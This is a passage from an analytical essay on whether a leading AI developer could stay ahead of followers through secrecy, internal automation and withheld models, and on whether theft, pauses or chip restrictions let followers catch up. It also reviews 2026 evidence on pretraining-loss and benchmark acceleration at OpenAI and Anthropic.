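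Automation could make secrets easier to keep. If AI systems do the research, fewer people need to know the details, so rivals have fewer people to hire away or recruit as spies. Kokotajlo expects the number of people who know the important secrets to fall to zero. He also thinks the leader could stop its AI systems from leaking much more easily than it could stop an industry full of people, and that its better AI would defend it against hackers.

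On the other hand, replacing staff with AI puts more of a company's secrets in one place. Copying an AI system trained on the company's internal research might give a thief much more than recruiting one engineer would. Leaks could therefore become less frequent but more damaging, which would make the follower's progress less steady and harder to predict.

Keeping the best models internal also slows followers by leaving them with worse tools for copying. Davidson pointed out that if several American companies sold equally good AI, German companies could use it to copy American products. A company with no close competitor would have good reason to forbid this. Kokotajlo expects such a company to keep its best AI for itself and sell the second best, so customers copying its inventions would always have weaker AI than the company had when it created them.

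Secrecy also has disadvantages for the leader. In the review, Kokotajlo noted that a project loses revenue by not selling its innovations, which might allow a less secretive competitor to overtake it. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, the leader also depends on other developers continuing to publish. If they all stopped, both the leader and the follower would progress more slowly.

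### What would help the follower

Diminishing returns in the leader's research help the follower, though perhaps less than one would expect. In the 24-unit example, a follower with a stolen model redid the leader's year of research in eight months, while the leader found another 24 units. If new techniques had become twice as hard to find, the leader would have found only 12 units in those eight months, halving the technique gap. But the follower would then have to find the same 12 units at the same slow pace, so the gap would stay at 12 units and the time lag at eight months unless the follower had clues or some techniques leaked.

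If the leader stops completely, however, a follower that keeps working will eventually catch up. The leader might stop because no further progress is possible or because it chooses to. Kaplan describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for developers to adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A developer would not pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough.

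If only the leader waits, and waits longer than its time lead, a follower can catch up or overtake it. A shorter wait only reduces the lead. In the explosive-growth example, a three-month wait would cut the follower's lag from six months to three, and five weeks before T the leader would be 3.5 times ahead instead of six times. If the limit applied only to pretraining loss, the leader could also keep improving its models through reinforcement learning, which that loss does not measure.

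Repeated theft could have a similar effect. The follower in *AI 2027* expected to succeed only once, but a follower that stole the leader's latest model every three months would never have weights more than three months old. This would limit the lag but not the technique gap. As with leaks, the thefts would have to become more frequent as the leader's research sped up, and the follower would have to overcome better defences.

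A follower with political power might instead try to slow the leader down. Sytsma simulated this by having the follower act once the leader's income was five times its own. In the harsher version, the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and the supplies it needs to expand. These restrictions kept the income gap below 100-fold within the 20 years in only 3% to 12% of the cases where the technology gap fed itself, depending on how strong they were, and in 30% to 93% of the other cases. Acting earlier helped most when the technology gap fed itself, but even then strong measures worked only about a quarter of the time.

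### Evidence that leaders are speeding up

All of this matters more if leading developers are already accelerating. The most striking evidence of this comes from OpenAI's figures on pretraining loss, which Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. OpenAI tested 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. It measured log-perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

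Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. Nine months at the new pace bring more improvement than five years at the old one, so a follower still moving at the old pace would quickly fall behind.

But automated research may not be the cause of the change. A forum user argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem in about March 2026, two years of ordinary human research took effect all at once, and OpenAI could train larger models with computing power it had not been able to use well. If that is right, the steep fall is a one-off recovery and should soon slow down.

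The backlog alone doesn't seem large enough to explain the acceleration. Two years at the old rate would add about 0.044, while nine months at the new rate add about 0.117. But the old rate includes the years when pretraining had stalled, so OpenAI might have improved faster without the stall. The larger training runs could account for much of the rest. It will take more models to tell whether this is a catch-up within one company or a lasting acceleration.

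Other measures show a smaller change or none. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR noted in December that two broad indices of model ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index and MCI, had not broken from their trends when perplexity did. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. In November, METR researchers had warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

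EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. This is consistent with METR's estimate that the company's pace of progress has about doubled, though METR had no decisive evidence that AI caused the change.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation, that each company sped up once and Anthropic might have gone through the same change as OpenAI about a year later. OpenAI's scores on the Epoch index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. AI agents were too weak at the time to explain that acceleration. Anthropic's scores also began rising about twice as fast in late 2025.

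Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also links the faster progress to reasoning models. It found no acceleration on one of its four measures, a programming test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. Developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on such tasks, so the gains may be larger in the areas they train for than in AI ability overall.

If nostalgebraist is right, OpenAI and Anthropic behaved much like the two cars. OpenAI accelerated first and pulled ahead. Anthropic accelerated later and caught up because it had been improving slightly faster before its acceleration and still was afterwards. But this happened while OpenAI was selling its reasoning models and had announced the basic idea behind them. If a leader kept both secret, its follower might start accelerating much later.
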